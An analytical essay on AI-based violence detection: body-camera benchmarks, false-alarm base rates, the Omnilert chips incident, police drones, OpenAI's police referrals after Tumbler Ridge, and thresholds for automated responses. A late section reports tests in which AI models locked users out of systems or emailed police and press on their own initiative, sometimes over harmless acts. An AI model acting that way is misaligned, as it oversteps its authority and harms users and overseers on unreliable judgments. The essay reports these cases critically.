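*From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested AI models on 27 recordings from British officers' body-worn cameras, 118 minutes in all, which police forces and news outlets had published. Each model had to list events of 16 kinds, such as a handcuffing or the use of a Taser, and say when each began and ended. Models with audio input also had to transcribe the speech and label each speaker as an officer, a member of the public or someone else. The researchers compared the reported events with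 a reference list that other AI models had drafted and two people had corrected. A further AI model judged whether each reported event appeared in the recording, and it agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 sampled events.

The best system, which was the researchers' own, reached an F1 of 63.1 out of 100, slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 60.6. Of the events the researchers' system reported, 13.6% had no support in the recordings, and it attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker. For the weakest system, these figures were 29.5% and 47.6%. The systems' F1 scores ranged from 37.8 to 49.7 in the three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise, which is discouraging because a real attack is likely to sound similar.

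The systems took 24 to 39 seconds to process each minute of footage, which is faster than watching it. But they processed recordings in segments of up to two minutes, so the test provides little evidence about live alarms. Mustafa and Husain propose such systems only for reviewing footage afterwards, with a person checking every output that anyone uses. They also caution that the test set is small and that the models' training data may have included the publicized incidents, which would inflate the scores.

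They also tested a tool that British police already use to match a photograph of a recovered knife with a catalogue of 543 types. Its score on a standard measure of ranking accuracy fell from 86.5% on moderately difficult photographs to 65.3% on hard ones, many of which came from real investigations. Anyone buying a detector should ask for results in bad light and at awkward angles, because the headline figure may come from easier pictures.

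### Why most alerts about rare attacks are false

Suppose a network of cameras makes 1,000,000 sightings of people a day, and one of them is of an armed attacker. The detector catches 95% of attackers and falsely flags 0.01% of harmless sightings, or one in 10,000. On an average day it gives 0.95 true alerts and about 100 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are true, is about 0.9%, or roughly one in 106.

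A second check that passes 95% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones would leave about 0.90 true alerts and one false alert each day, raising precision to about 47%. But the two stages together would miss nearly 10% of attackers, compared with 5% for the detector alone.

Assuming an attacker every day is very pessimistic for most places. If one came every thousand days, the same two stages would pass about 1,000 false alerts for every 0.9 true ones, and precision would fall below 0.1%. Base rates also explain why the systems in the police-video test look much more reliable than this imaginary detector. The recordings supported about 86% of the events that the best system reported, but people had published those recordings because something happened in them. The same system would probably do far worse on a month of footage from an empty corridor.

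The figure of 47% also depends on the second check being independent, meaning that a harmless scene that fooled the detector is no more likely than any other harmless scene to fool the checker. In practice, it usually is more likely. Suppose that 10 of the 100 false alerts each day show objects that look like guns, and that the checker passes half of these and 1% of the other 90. Then 5.9 false alerts get through each day instead of one.

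| Stage | True alerts per day | False alerts per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |
| With an independent check | 0.90 | 1 | 47% |
| With a check fooled by the same lookalikes | 0.90 | 5.9 | 13% |

The buyer needs to know how often a vendor's reviewers wrongly confirm an attack when shown harmless pictures that the detector has already flagged. A vendor could truthfully claim an error rate of only 1% if it tested its reviewers on ordinary harmless pictures instead.

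In practice, checks share mistakes, partly because the reviewer usually sees the same image as the software, with the same glare and missing context. The alert also leads her to expect a gun. If the second check is another AI model, it may have learned from similar pictures and have similar blind spots. Reviewers can err in the other direction too. After cancelling 99 alerts in a row, a reviewer may cancel the hundredth without much thought. A better second check brings in new information, such as another camera angle, a sound or a phone call to a teacher in the room.

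### Three looks at one picture in Baltimore County

The false alert of 20 October 2025 went through several checks, one of which worked. Taki Allen, 16, had been eating Doritos and was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. The school system had introduced Omnilert in 2023 and ran it on more than 7,000 cameras.

The software flagged Allen that evening. Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image first and passed it to the school system because it closely resembled a gun, The Baltimore Banner reports. The alert came at 7:04 p.m., according to the school system's timeline, printed in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*. By 7:06 the director of school safety, a safety manager and a facilitator from the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. Under the school system's rules,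 nobody should have taken further action.

But fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The school's principal also received it, for information only. She opened the link on a phone and enlarged the picture. The state's inspector general for education later found that zooming in like this could cause a user to miss the text message cancelling the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.

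The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him, searched him and found the bag. In an interview quoted by ABC 17 News, he said he wondered, "was I about to die?" WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes footage of the officers studying the alert image afterwards. Several concluded that it looked more like a bag than a weapon.

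By then they knew it was a bag, which makes a bag easier to see, and Omnilert still maintains that most people would see a gun. But the case fits the arithmetic well. The company's reviewers repeated the software's mistake from its picture, while the school system's staff, who had the same picture and a short video, did not. The principal's intervention added no evidence and undid the one check that had worked. The report that reached the officers no longer included the fact that software had raised the alarm or that three people had rejected it. One of those three worked with the same police department and had helped to cancel the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

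The school superintendent said the program had worked as intended by sending an alert for people to examine. This is a fair defence of the software, but what happened to Allen depended on the whole process, including how people handled the alert. The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, train staff and police twice a year, and have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The school system accepted the recommendations.

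Whether race played a part is still in dispute. The inspector general found no bias and reported that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen's grandfather still believes that the software picks out Black people, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. He also doubts that the principal would have reported a group of white students. A program that ignores race can still make more mistakes about one group than another, for example if its cameras capture dark skin poorly in low light. Settling the dispute would require comparing false alarm rates between groups and separately examining how staff respond to the alerts.

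The inspector general also found that fewer than 1% of the system's thousands of alerts had required a call to the police. That figure is not the system's precision, because an alert can correctly identify an object that turns out not to require police. Charles County, in southern Maryland, also uses Omnilert and reports no false positives. But its head of school security describes contacting parents after alerts about pupils playing with toy weapons, so he apparently counts a toy gun as a correct detection. That is reasonable as a test of the software, but a child with a toy gun could still be at risk if armed officers responded.

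Charles County sends alerts only to its security team. With fewer recipients, a cancellation is less likely to be missed, but nobody else can notice if the team cancels a real alert. After the Kenwood incident, an Omnilert alert led to a search of another Baltimore County high school, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. Staff moved students to a supervised area, and officers found no weapon.

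### Drones that look before officers arrive

A drone as first responder is a police drone sent to an emergency call to show the scene before officers arrive. It provides a better second check than a reviewer examining the original picture, because it films the scene later and from another angle. The pilot still knows what the caller reported, so the check is not fully independent.

Police in Redmond, Washington, sent a drone after a caller reported three teenagers in ski masks pointing guns at people and cars. *How Redmond PD built a 2-minute drone response program*, by Axon, which sells the system, presents the case as a great success. Axon claims that the drone identified the guns as airsoft weapons, which fire plastic pellets, and that this dramatically changed how the officers approached. *Police use drone to help stop teens with airsoft guns*, by the local broadcaster KIRO 7, describes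 a smaller role for the drone. The drone found the teenagers, and its pilot saw one of them carrying what looked like a rifle, which the boy later dropped in a flower bed. Officers took all three into custody safely, and the guns were "later found to be" realistic airsoft replicas. The police released the boys to their parents.

If KIRO 7 is right, the drone showed officers where the boys were and that one had put his gun down, but not that the guns were replicas. That was still useful because an officer who knows that a suspect has dropped his gun has less reason to shoot. Manufacturers design replicas to look real, so an overhead camera may not be able to distinguish them from real guns.

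A case in nearby Everett is a clearer example of a drone correcting a report. On 14 January 2026, police received a report of a man pointing a gun, or something similar, at passers-by. According to the police account in My Everett News' *Everett Police Share Drone Footage of Man Threatening People* (2026), the drone arrived just before the officers, and its operator saw that the object was a lighter.

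Such a check works only if the drone arrives in time, and the published arrival times come from police forces and companies that benefit from good figures. Axon, the vendor, gives Redmond's average as one minute and 33 seconds, with the drone first on the scene in 80.1% of deployments. Redmond's police chief claimed at a conference session sponsored by the drone maker Skydio that his drones could reach anywhere in the city in 90 seconds or less, according to Police1's *IACP 2025 Quick Take*. If both figures measure the same thing, they are inconsistent, because the average is longer than the claimed maximum. KIRO 7 gives two to three minutes. The figures may differ because of when timing starts, since Redmond's pilots can listen to emergency calls live and launch before the dispatcher has finished entering the details.

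Police in Lakewood, Colorado, say that their drone arrived first 80% of the time in its first six months. The *Everett PD Flight Dashboard* has shown an average response of 22.8 seconds, but over only 15 calls, and the drone was first on the scene for just 40% of them. The *2025 Bellevue Police Annual Report to the Community* puts officers' average response to the most urgent calls at three minutes and 50 seconds. Bellevue borders Redmond, so the comparison is plausible, but the two forces may measure response times differently. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that a drone could give officers about two minutes' warning of what they will find.

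A drone can also show that no officer needs to come. Axon reports that Redmond's drones closed 434 calls without officers in 2025, about one in six of the calls they attended. Redmond's police chief insists that every pilot be a sworn officer, because the pilot may have to judge whether a crime is taking place. *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Skydio's chief executive expects police forces to expand without one operator for every drone. That would make drones cheaper, but a pilot who watches four screens will check each one less carefully. A drone overhead is also of little use indoors, where much violence happens.

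### Faster detection and less violence

A sensor can work as its maker promises without making anyone safer, because the attack may be over before help comes or the attacker may not care that a camera is watching. Evaluations of gunshot sensors suggest that this happens often. *Gunshot detection technology effect on gun violence in Kansas City, Missouri* (Piza et al., 2024) compared the area covered by sensors with similar places elsewhere in the city. Police collected more ballistic evidence where there were sensors, but the number of people shot did not fall. *Impact of ShotSpotter Technology on Firearm Homicides and Arrests Among Large Metropolitan Counties* (Doucette et al., 2021) followed 68 counties from 1999 to 2016 and found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. Sensors usually cover only part of a county, so the study could have missed a local benefit.

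Cameras have a better record against crime in general than against violence. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh, Farrington and Thomas, 2019) combined 40 years of evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras compared with areas without them. The effect was strongest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. Violence may be harder to deter because a drunk man in a fight probably hasn't looked for a camera, while a thief planning to steal a car can see one and go elsewhere.

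Some camera schemes have done better. *Effect of urban closed circuit television on assault injury and violence detection* (Sivarajasingam, Shepherd and Matthews, 2003) used hospital records as well as police records. In English towns that installed cameras, fewer people came to emergency departments with assault injuries, while the number rose in comparison towns. Yet the police recorded more violence in the towns with cameras, presumably because they noticed more of it. The cameras may have helped officers reach fights before anyone was badly hurt. Judged by police records alone, the cameras would have seemed to fail.

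*The effects of merging proactive CCTV monitoring with directed police patrol* (Piza, Caplan, Kennedy and Gilchrist, 2015) reports a randomized trial in Newark, New Jersey, in which some camera areas got an extra operator and dedicated patrol cars that could respond at once to what the operator saw. Violent crime fell in those areas compared with areas that had ordinary camera monitoring. The trial tested the operator and the patrols together, so the difference can't be attributed to detection alone. The result suggests that money spent on cameras is partly wasted if nobody is free to respond.

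A faster response has benefits even when it prevents no attacks. *The Effect of Police Response Time on Crime Clearance Rates* (Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier, 2018) estimated that a 10% longer response time in Greater Manchester reduced the chance of solving a crime by 4.7 percentage points. An ambulance that comes sooner may save someone who has already been shot, a benefit that a count of shootings would not show.

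Nobody has yet tested drones in a comparable way. San Francisco's police commander told the Skydio session that car burglaries had fallen by 74% since the city's drone programme began and that overall crime was down by about 30%, but he did not attribute either fall to the drones. Gun-detection software in schools is even harder to evaluate, because shootings are so rare that a district could use it for decades without having one. Researchers can carry replica guns past the cameras and count how many the software detects. To find out whether it saves lives, they would have to pool records from thousands of schools over many years, including schools that never bought it.

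## Deciding when warning signs justify telling the police

Cameras and microphones usually detect an attack only after someone has drawn or fired a weapon. The attacker may have written about it months earlier to a friend or a chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot can then make a referral, which is a report to the police about a user who is a suspected threat. A referral often rests on words alone, and although it is not itself a use of force, it can bring armed officers to someone's door.

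### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northeastern British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed two relatives at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at the town's secondary school, and died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound.

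OpenAI acknowledges closing the account without reporting it. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for a referral required. She also disclosed that the ban had not kept the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI employees contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologized publicly for not alerting them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

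British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in California on 21 September 2026, after 37 other American lawsuits over the shooting. The province alleges more than OpenAI admits. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* summarizes its claim that reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but OpenAI's leaders declined because the case did not meet a "higher threshold". No court has ruled on this claim. If it is true, the reviewers were right to recommend a referral, their managers overruled them, and better detection would not have helped.

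Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* reports that the province also asserts one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the shooting. That is possible but far from certain. The police had already dealt with the attacker over mental health concerns, so a call might have given them the information they were missing or added little to what they knew. Outsiders can't judge, because OpenAI has not published the conversations. The company has also asked a court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner for documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

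### How OpenAI's threshold moved

In August 2025, two months after closing the account, OpenAI told users that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many users were furious to learn that the company scanned their conversations at all.

By February 2026 the criteria had changed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made them more flexible "several months ago", because a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that OpenAI would have referred the Tumbler Ridge account under the new criteria. Global News asked exactly when the change took effect and got no answer (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). O'Leary's wording suggests that it came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria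 to accounts it had recently closed under the old ones. Any company that lowers its threshold should review the users it has already banned for violence, since they are obvious candidates for referral.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current procedure. Automated tools flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The post omits the earlier wording "may refer" and "serious physical", but it may not reflect the internal rules.

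The word "imminent" remains in every revision, though it is an odd one for the purpose. The Tumbler Ridge attack came nearly eight months after the ban, so OpenAI was right in June 2025 that it was not imminent in the ordinary sense. Yet the company now believes it should have made a referral, so the word must mean something looser here than in the law of self-defence, where it limits the use of force. Telling the police is a milder step than using force, and it is most useful when there is still time to act. A better test for a referral would be how serious the threat is and how likely the person is to carry it out. The time remaining would then determine how urgently anyone needs to act.

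Closing a user's account makes it riskier to wait before telling the police. A therapist who is unsure about a patient can see him again next week. A company that bans a user can no longer tell whether he is calming down or buying a gun, unless he comes back under another name. So the natural time to decide whether to report someone is when the company decides to ban him for planning violence. Reporting everyone the company bans would be unreasonable, but the company should at least record why it did not report someone.

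### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI claimed in a post on 30 October 2026, "Community safety report and new protections for teens", that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September and that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the post omitted which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests, and how the total compared with earlier quarters. Bot Mutiny observes in *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) that nobody outside the company can check the figure. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including any particular statistic.

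The post linked to two news stories as evidence. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing, over two months, how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The police held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to keep away from his son. That puts his detention around 20 June, so OpenAI made the referral before the quarter it was describing.

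The published facts about the Brazilian case do not establish whether a child's life was saved or an innocent man spent two months in jail. The man's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, that is a serious flaw, because a sentence about killing someone reads differently if the chatbot has just proposed a crime story. The police should receive the whole conversation.

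A referral also bypasses a judge. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires governments that want a user's data to present valid legal process, unless OpenAI believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests. The company later made more than 200 referrals on its own initiative in half that time. The periods differ, and a referral may contain less than a full response to a warrant would, but OpenAI now appears to alert the police about its users more often than governments request the content of users' data.

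### The therapist's duty, and whether a chatbot company shares it

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar but let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The state legislature later made therapists liable only when the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

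The court therefore asked for more than a call to the police, which the psychologist had already made. Tarasoff needed a warning. A chatbot company often won't be able to give one, because it may not know who "my ex" or "the kids at school" are, but the police can find out.

According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), no court has yet applied such a duty to an AI company. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 OpenAI told the federal court in California that it should not be held to the standard for psychotherapists. OpenAI has a reasonable case, because a therapist has a professional relationship with a few dozen patients, whom she meets in person and can question. OpenAI did not agree to treat any of its hundreds of millions of users, and its employees will never hear of most of them.

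But the comparison is closest on the point that matters most to the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. By the time OpenAI closed the account, people had read the flagged material and judged the user too dangerous to keep as a customer. Having so many users explains why a company misses most threats, but it doesn't explain why the company would stay silent about one that its staff had found and taken seriously. A duty that began once staff had made that judgment would be fairly narrow and would not require the company to discover every dangerous user.

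If liability depended on what reviewers had concluded, a company could reduce its legal risk by reviewing less. A legislature could respond by requiring companies to screen conversations, but that would mean ordering the surveillance of every chatbot user to find a handful of people.

There is also some evidence that duties to warn can backfire. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared American states that imposed a mandatory duty to warn on therapists with states that did not, and estimated that the mandatory laws raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may hide violent thoughts from a therapist who must report them, and therapists may avoid patients who have such thoughts. The comparison may mislead, because states that pass such laws may differ in other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that more reporting will reduce deaths.

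### What the law already requires

American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but not to search for it. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, over 300 times its violence referrals for the same period, if those are estimated by doubling the quarterly figure. Part of the reason is that software can match a known illegal image against a database, while a threat needs interpretation. For threats of violence, federal law lets companies disclose messages in an emergency but does not generally require them to. In June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside Europe and the United States also allowed but did not require the company to share data with the authorities to protect the public.

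Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the police promptly if it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has taken place, is taking place or is likely to. How far this covers private conversations with a chatbot is debatable, because the law defines hosting as storing what users supply, and a chatbot also writes replies. Germany's criminal code punishes anyone, including a company employee, who receives credible information about a planned murder and fails to report it in time.

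BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that Canada's justice minister threatened legislation after OpenAI's first meeting with the government. British Columbia's attorney general has since asked for changes to the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held accountable for criminal conduct arising from their technologies. Those changes would be broader than a duty to report, and they would not specify which conversations a reviewer should pass on to the police.

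Other companies also rely largely on their own judgement. Under its rules for Facebook and Instagram, Meta works with the police when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm. The Southport Inquiry, which is examining the murder of three girls at a dance class in England in 2024, heard from the head of UK public policy at Google's YouTube. He testified that reporting every piece of hate speech YouTube removes would be impractical and that the authorities would be "inundated", according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. He is surely right about hate speech in general, but his argument is weaker for specific threats to kill, which are much rarer. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not report people to outsiders without authorization, but this rule does not cover what Anthropic's staff should do.

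### Lives saved and lives disrupted

Referrals to the police could save lives because many attackers tell someone about their plans first. The US Secret Service studied 67 averted plots against American schools from 2006 to 2018. Most came to light because the plotters had communicated their intentions, and classmates often reported them. If a student now confides a plan to a chatbot instead of a friend, the company that runs the chatbot may be the only one able to report it.

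Screening software will also raise many false alarms, for the same reason that gun detectors do. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 100 will carry out an attack this year. The software flags 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. It would flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 other people, or roughly 1,100 people for each attacker it detects.

Human review can remove most of the wrong flags. But if reviewers kept all 90 attackers and referred 800 people a year, about the pace OpenAI reports, nearly nine in ten of those referred would still be people who were not going to attack. The figure of 100 attackers is invented, and some of the other 710 people might be stalkers or violent husbands the police should know about. The real proportion can be measured only from the outcomes of referrals, so a count of referrals alone is uninformative.

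The harm from a wrong referral depends mainly on what the police do with it. Eight hundred conversations with a calm officer would be justified if they prevented one attack like Tumbler Ridge, but eight hundred armed raids would not be, particularly since many of the people involved would be in a mental health crisis. The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the United States suggests that about one in five of those killed had shown signs of mental illness. When a referral is forwarded to another country, as the FBI forwarded OpenAI's to Brazil, the company can have little idea how the police there will respond.

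Some groups would probably receive more of these visits than others. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that software trained to detect offensive language was up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if an African American wrote it, partly because the people who labelled the training data misread the dialect. Screening for threats could make similar mistakes with slang, song lyrics or messages written in a second language. OpenAI has human reviewers to catch such mistakes, but has published no error rates by group or language.

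The people who stop seeking help are the hardest to count. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its users have conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to MLex's *OpenAI estimates 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent* (2025). For a billion users, that would be 1.5 million people a week. The company said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect privacy, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) makes an exception for users under 18 in rare cases of acute distress.

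That line is sensible, but a desperate person may not know where it is. Someone who is suicidal and also furious with his father could easily decide to say nothing about either, for fear of being reported. If even a small fraction of 1.5 million people kept silent, the harm could outweigh the benefit of the attacks prevented, though nobody has measured whether they do. Companies could reduce that fear by stating plainly in the product what they do and don't report.

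A referral can also fail after it arrives. The man who murdered the girls in Southport had been referred three times to Prevent, the British programme meant to divert people from terrorism, and the inquiry found that he could and should have been stopped. Sending more reports without hiring more people to read them would make this kind of failure more likely.

On balance, a company should tell the police when a trained reviewer who has read the whole conversation believes that the user is seriously considering killing or gravely injuring someone. The user need not have named a date. Anger, dark fiction and curiosity about past crimes would not be enough by themselves. This standard would miss some attackers, including all those who never mention their plans.

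### Lists of dangerous people

A referral at least starts from something the person wrote. Police forces have also tried to use records to identify dangerous people before those people have threatened anybody.

In 2013 Chicago's police piloted a list of 426 people whom a statistical model rated at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence. The ratings were based partly on people's links, through past arrests, to homicide victims. The department gave the names to local commanders, who were supposed to take preventive action. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot by comparing people on the list with people who were not on it but had similar backgrounds, criminal records and social ties, and by examining whether the city's homicide trend changed.

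People on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, and the city's homicide trend showed no effect either. But they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects for shootings that had already happened. People were not assigned to the list at random, so those on it may also have differed from the comparison group in ways the matching missed. Commanders received little guidance on what to do with the names, so the pilot shows more about how busy officers use such a list than about whether offering those people help would have worked.

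The list then grew, and later versions scored nearly 400,000 people before the department abandoned the programme in 2019. The city's inspector general criticized it the following year, partly for counting arrests that had never led to a conviction.

In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents about a "homicide prediction project" at Britain's Ministry of Justice, which had renamed it "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment". The project used Greater Manchester Police records on between 100,000 and 500,000 people. Statewatch says the records covered victims and other people without convictions, and included markers of mental illness and self-harm. The ministry replied that the project was only research and used data only on people with at least one conviction.

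The probation service already assesses how dangerous offenders are, and if the ministry is right, the project may do little harm while it remains research. But England and Wales record fewer than 600 homicides a year, so even among people with convictions, almost nobody who gets a high score will go on to kill. A score built on mental health records would also give people another reason not to ask for help.

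### AI models that contact the authorities themselves

In tests, some AI models have decided on their own to contact the police. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a safety report published with the models, described scenarios in which Opus 4 found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. When it had command-line access and had been told to take initiative or act boldly, it frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing the police and the press. In one example, it reported falsified data from a drug trial. Anthropic commented that such whistleblowing might be appropriate in principle, but could go wrong if someone gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

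Models from other companies do this too. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a range of staged misconduct scenarios and found that the rate of reporting to outsiders varied widely between model families. Models reported substantially more often when the instructions urged them to act morally, and less often when the task was more complex or when they had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. Reporting that depends so much on the wording of a prompt is a poor basis for police work, because identical crimes could be treated differently.

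The models also misjudge what deserves a report. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another through simulated conversations, and tried it on 14 models. Some tried to expose plainly harmless "wrongdoing", such as a company putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water in the sea. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the models were responding more to the familiar pattern of a whistleblowing story than to any harm. Earlier that year, Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had Claude 3.5 Sonnet run a simulated vending machine business. In one run the model wrongly concluded that the business had closed, mistook a continuing $2 daily fee for a crime, and tried to report it to the FBI.

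These tests mostly concerned fraud and corporate cover-ups, and developers have since replaced the models involved, so the results do not show how often a current model would report a threat of violence or how often it would be right. They still show why a model should pass its suspicions to a human reviewer. The reviewer can read the user's earlier conversations and ask a colleague, and may notice a mistake, such as that the company accused of pollution has discharged only clean water into the sea.

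## Choosing the response that does least harm

When a protective system refers a case to the police, they choose the response. A system that detects an attack under way may have to choose a response itself, within seconds and on evidence that is often wrong. Its options range from sending a phone message to spraying someone in the face with pepper gel.

### From a warning to a spray

Alerting people is the mildest response and can save many lives, because people who know about a gunman can hide or leave. An alert does harm mainly when it sends people into danger. During the 2018 shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida, gunfire set off the fire alarm, and pupils on the third floor came out into a corridor that the gunman soon reached. People also learn to ignore alerts if many of them are false.

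Guiding people away by loudspeaker or robot protects them better than an alert alone if the system knows where the attacker is. If the system is wrong about his location, it may lead people to him, and they may well follow. Robinette and colleagues (2016) staged a fire emergency in which a robot showed people the way out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had just watched it navigate badly.

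Locking a door can separate an attacker from his victims without physical force. It can also leave a pupil in the corridor with him, or trap the victims inside. In a violent home, where the attacker usually has a key, locking the doors may only make it harder for the victims to escape.

A voice from a loudspeaker warning that the police are coming may be enough to stop an attacker who is wavering. It also gives an innocent person a chance to show what he is holding. But a sudden voice could provoke an attacker or startle someone harmless into a movement that looks threatening, and a deaf person will seem to disobey it.

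Sirens, strobe lights and smoke can distract an attacker or spoil his aim, but they affect everyone nearby. Strobes can trigger seizures in some people with epilepsy, and smoke can bring on an asthma attack. If smoke blinds a gunman, students trying to get past him won't be able to see either. The smoke might also set off the fire alarm, as the gunfire did in Parkland.

A robot can obstruct an attacker by standing in a doorway or driving into his path, giving other people time. But it can also trip a fleeing child or block the only exit. An innocent person cornered by a robot may shove or hit it, and the system should not treat this as proof that he is violent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) discusses a comparable mistake, in which a homeowner takes an innocent man for his twin, an escaped murderer, and aims a shotgun at him. On one leading account, the man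 is permitted to defend himself even though her mistake is reasonable. If so, a boy holding a bag of crisps is surely permitted to push away a robot that mistakes him for an attacker.

Incapacitation can stop an attacker who is determined to continue, but it can cause serious injuries. *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 31 studies of tear gas and pepper spray from 11 countries. Of the 5,131 injured people, two died and 58 suffered permanent disabilities. About three quarters of the injuries were minor, but 8.7% were severe enough to need professional medical care. The review counted only injuries that a medical professional had documented, and people who recover at home rarely appear in such records, so its figures do not measure how likely a person is to be injured when sprayed. The studies covered hand-held sprays,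 aerosols and canisters, so they are an imperfect guide to gel, which drifts less.

The review's findings about the circumstances of exposure are more useful to a school. Larger quantities of irritant in enclosed spaces and longer exposure made injuries worse, and a school corridor is an enclosed space. An operator also can't judge the dose of a pepper spray from the concentration on the label alone, because the strength of the pepper extract varies.

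When pepper spray is used in a crowd, the panic can do more damage than the chemical. In Turin in 2017, thieves used it in a crowd watching a football match on a screen, and the resulting stampede injured more than 1,500 people and killed at least two.

### How probable an attack must be

Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, pointed out that all self-defence is pre-emptive, since it comes before the act it is meant to prevent. At the time, almost none of the large literature on self-defence dealt with how probable that act must be. Philosophers have written more about this since. A person can act on an impression of danger without estimating its probability, but the designer of an automatic system has to set a threshold, even if it is only a score in a settings menu.

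A simple rule comes from comparing average results. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. Let B be the harm that a response prevents in a real attack, D the harm that the response itself does in a real attack, and C the harm that it does in a false alarm. With probability p, acting gains B − D. With probability 1 − p there is no attack, and acting costs C. Acting is better than doing nothing when

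p(B − D) > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C/(B + C − D).

The rule applies only when B is larger than D, because a response that does more harm than it prevents is not worth using even when the attack is certain.

In this example, all values are invented, and one unit is the harm of spraying an innocent person with pepper gel. A siren prevents 2 units of harm in a real attack and causes negligible harm, but it causes 0.01 units in a false alarm. Sounding it therefore reduces expected harm if the probability of a real attack is above 0.01/2.01, or about 0.5%. Gel prevents 5 units and causes 0.1 in a real attack, and causes 1 in a false alarm, so its threshold is 1/5.9, or about 17%.

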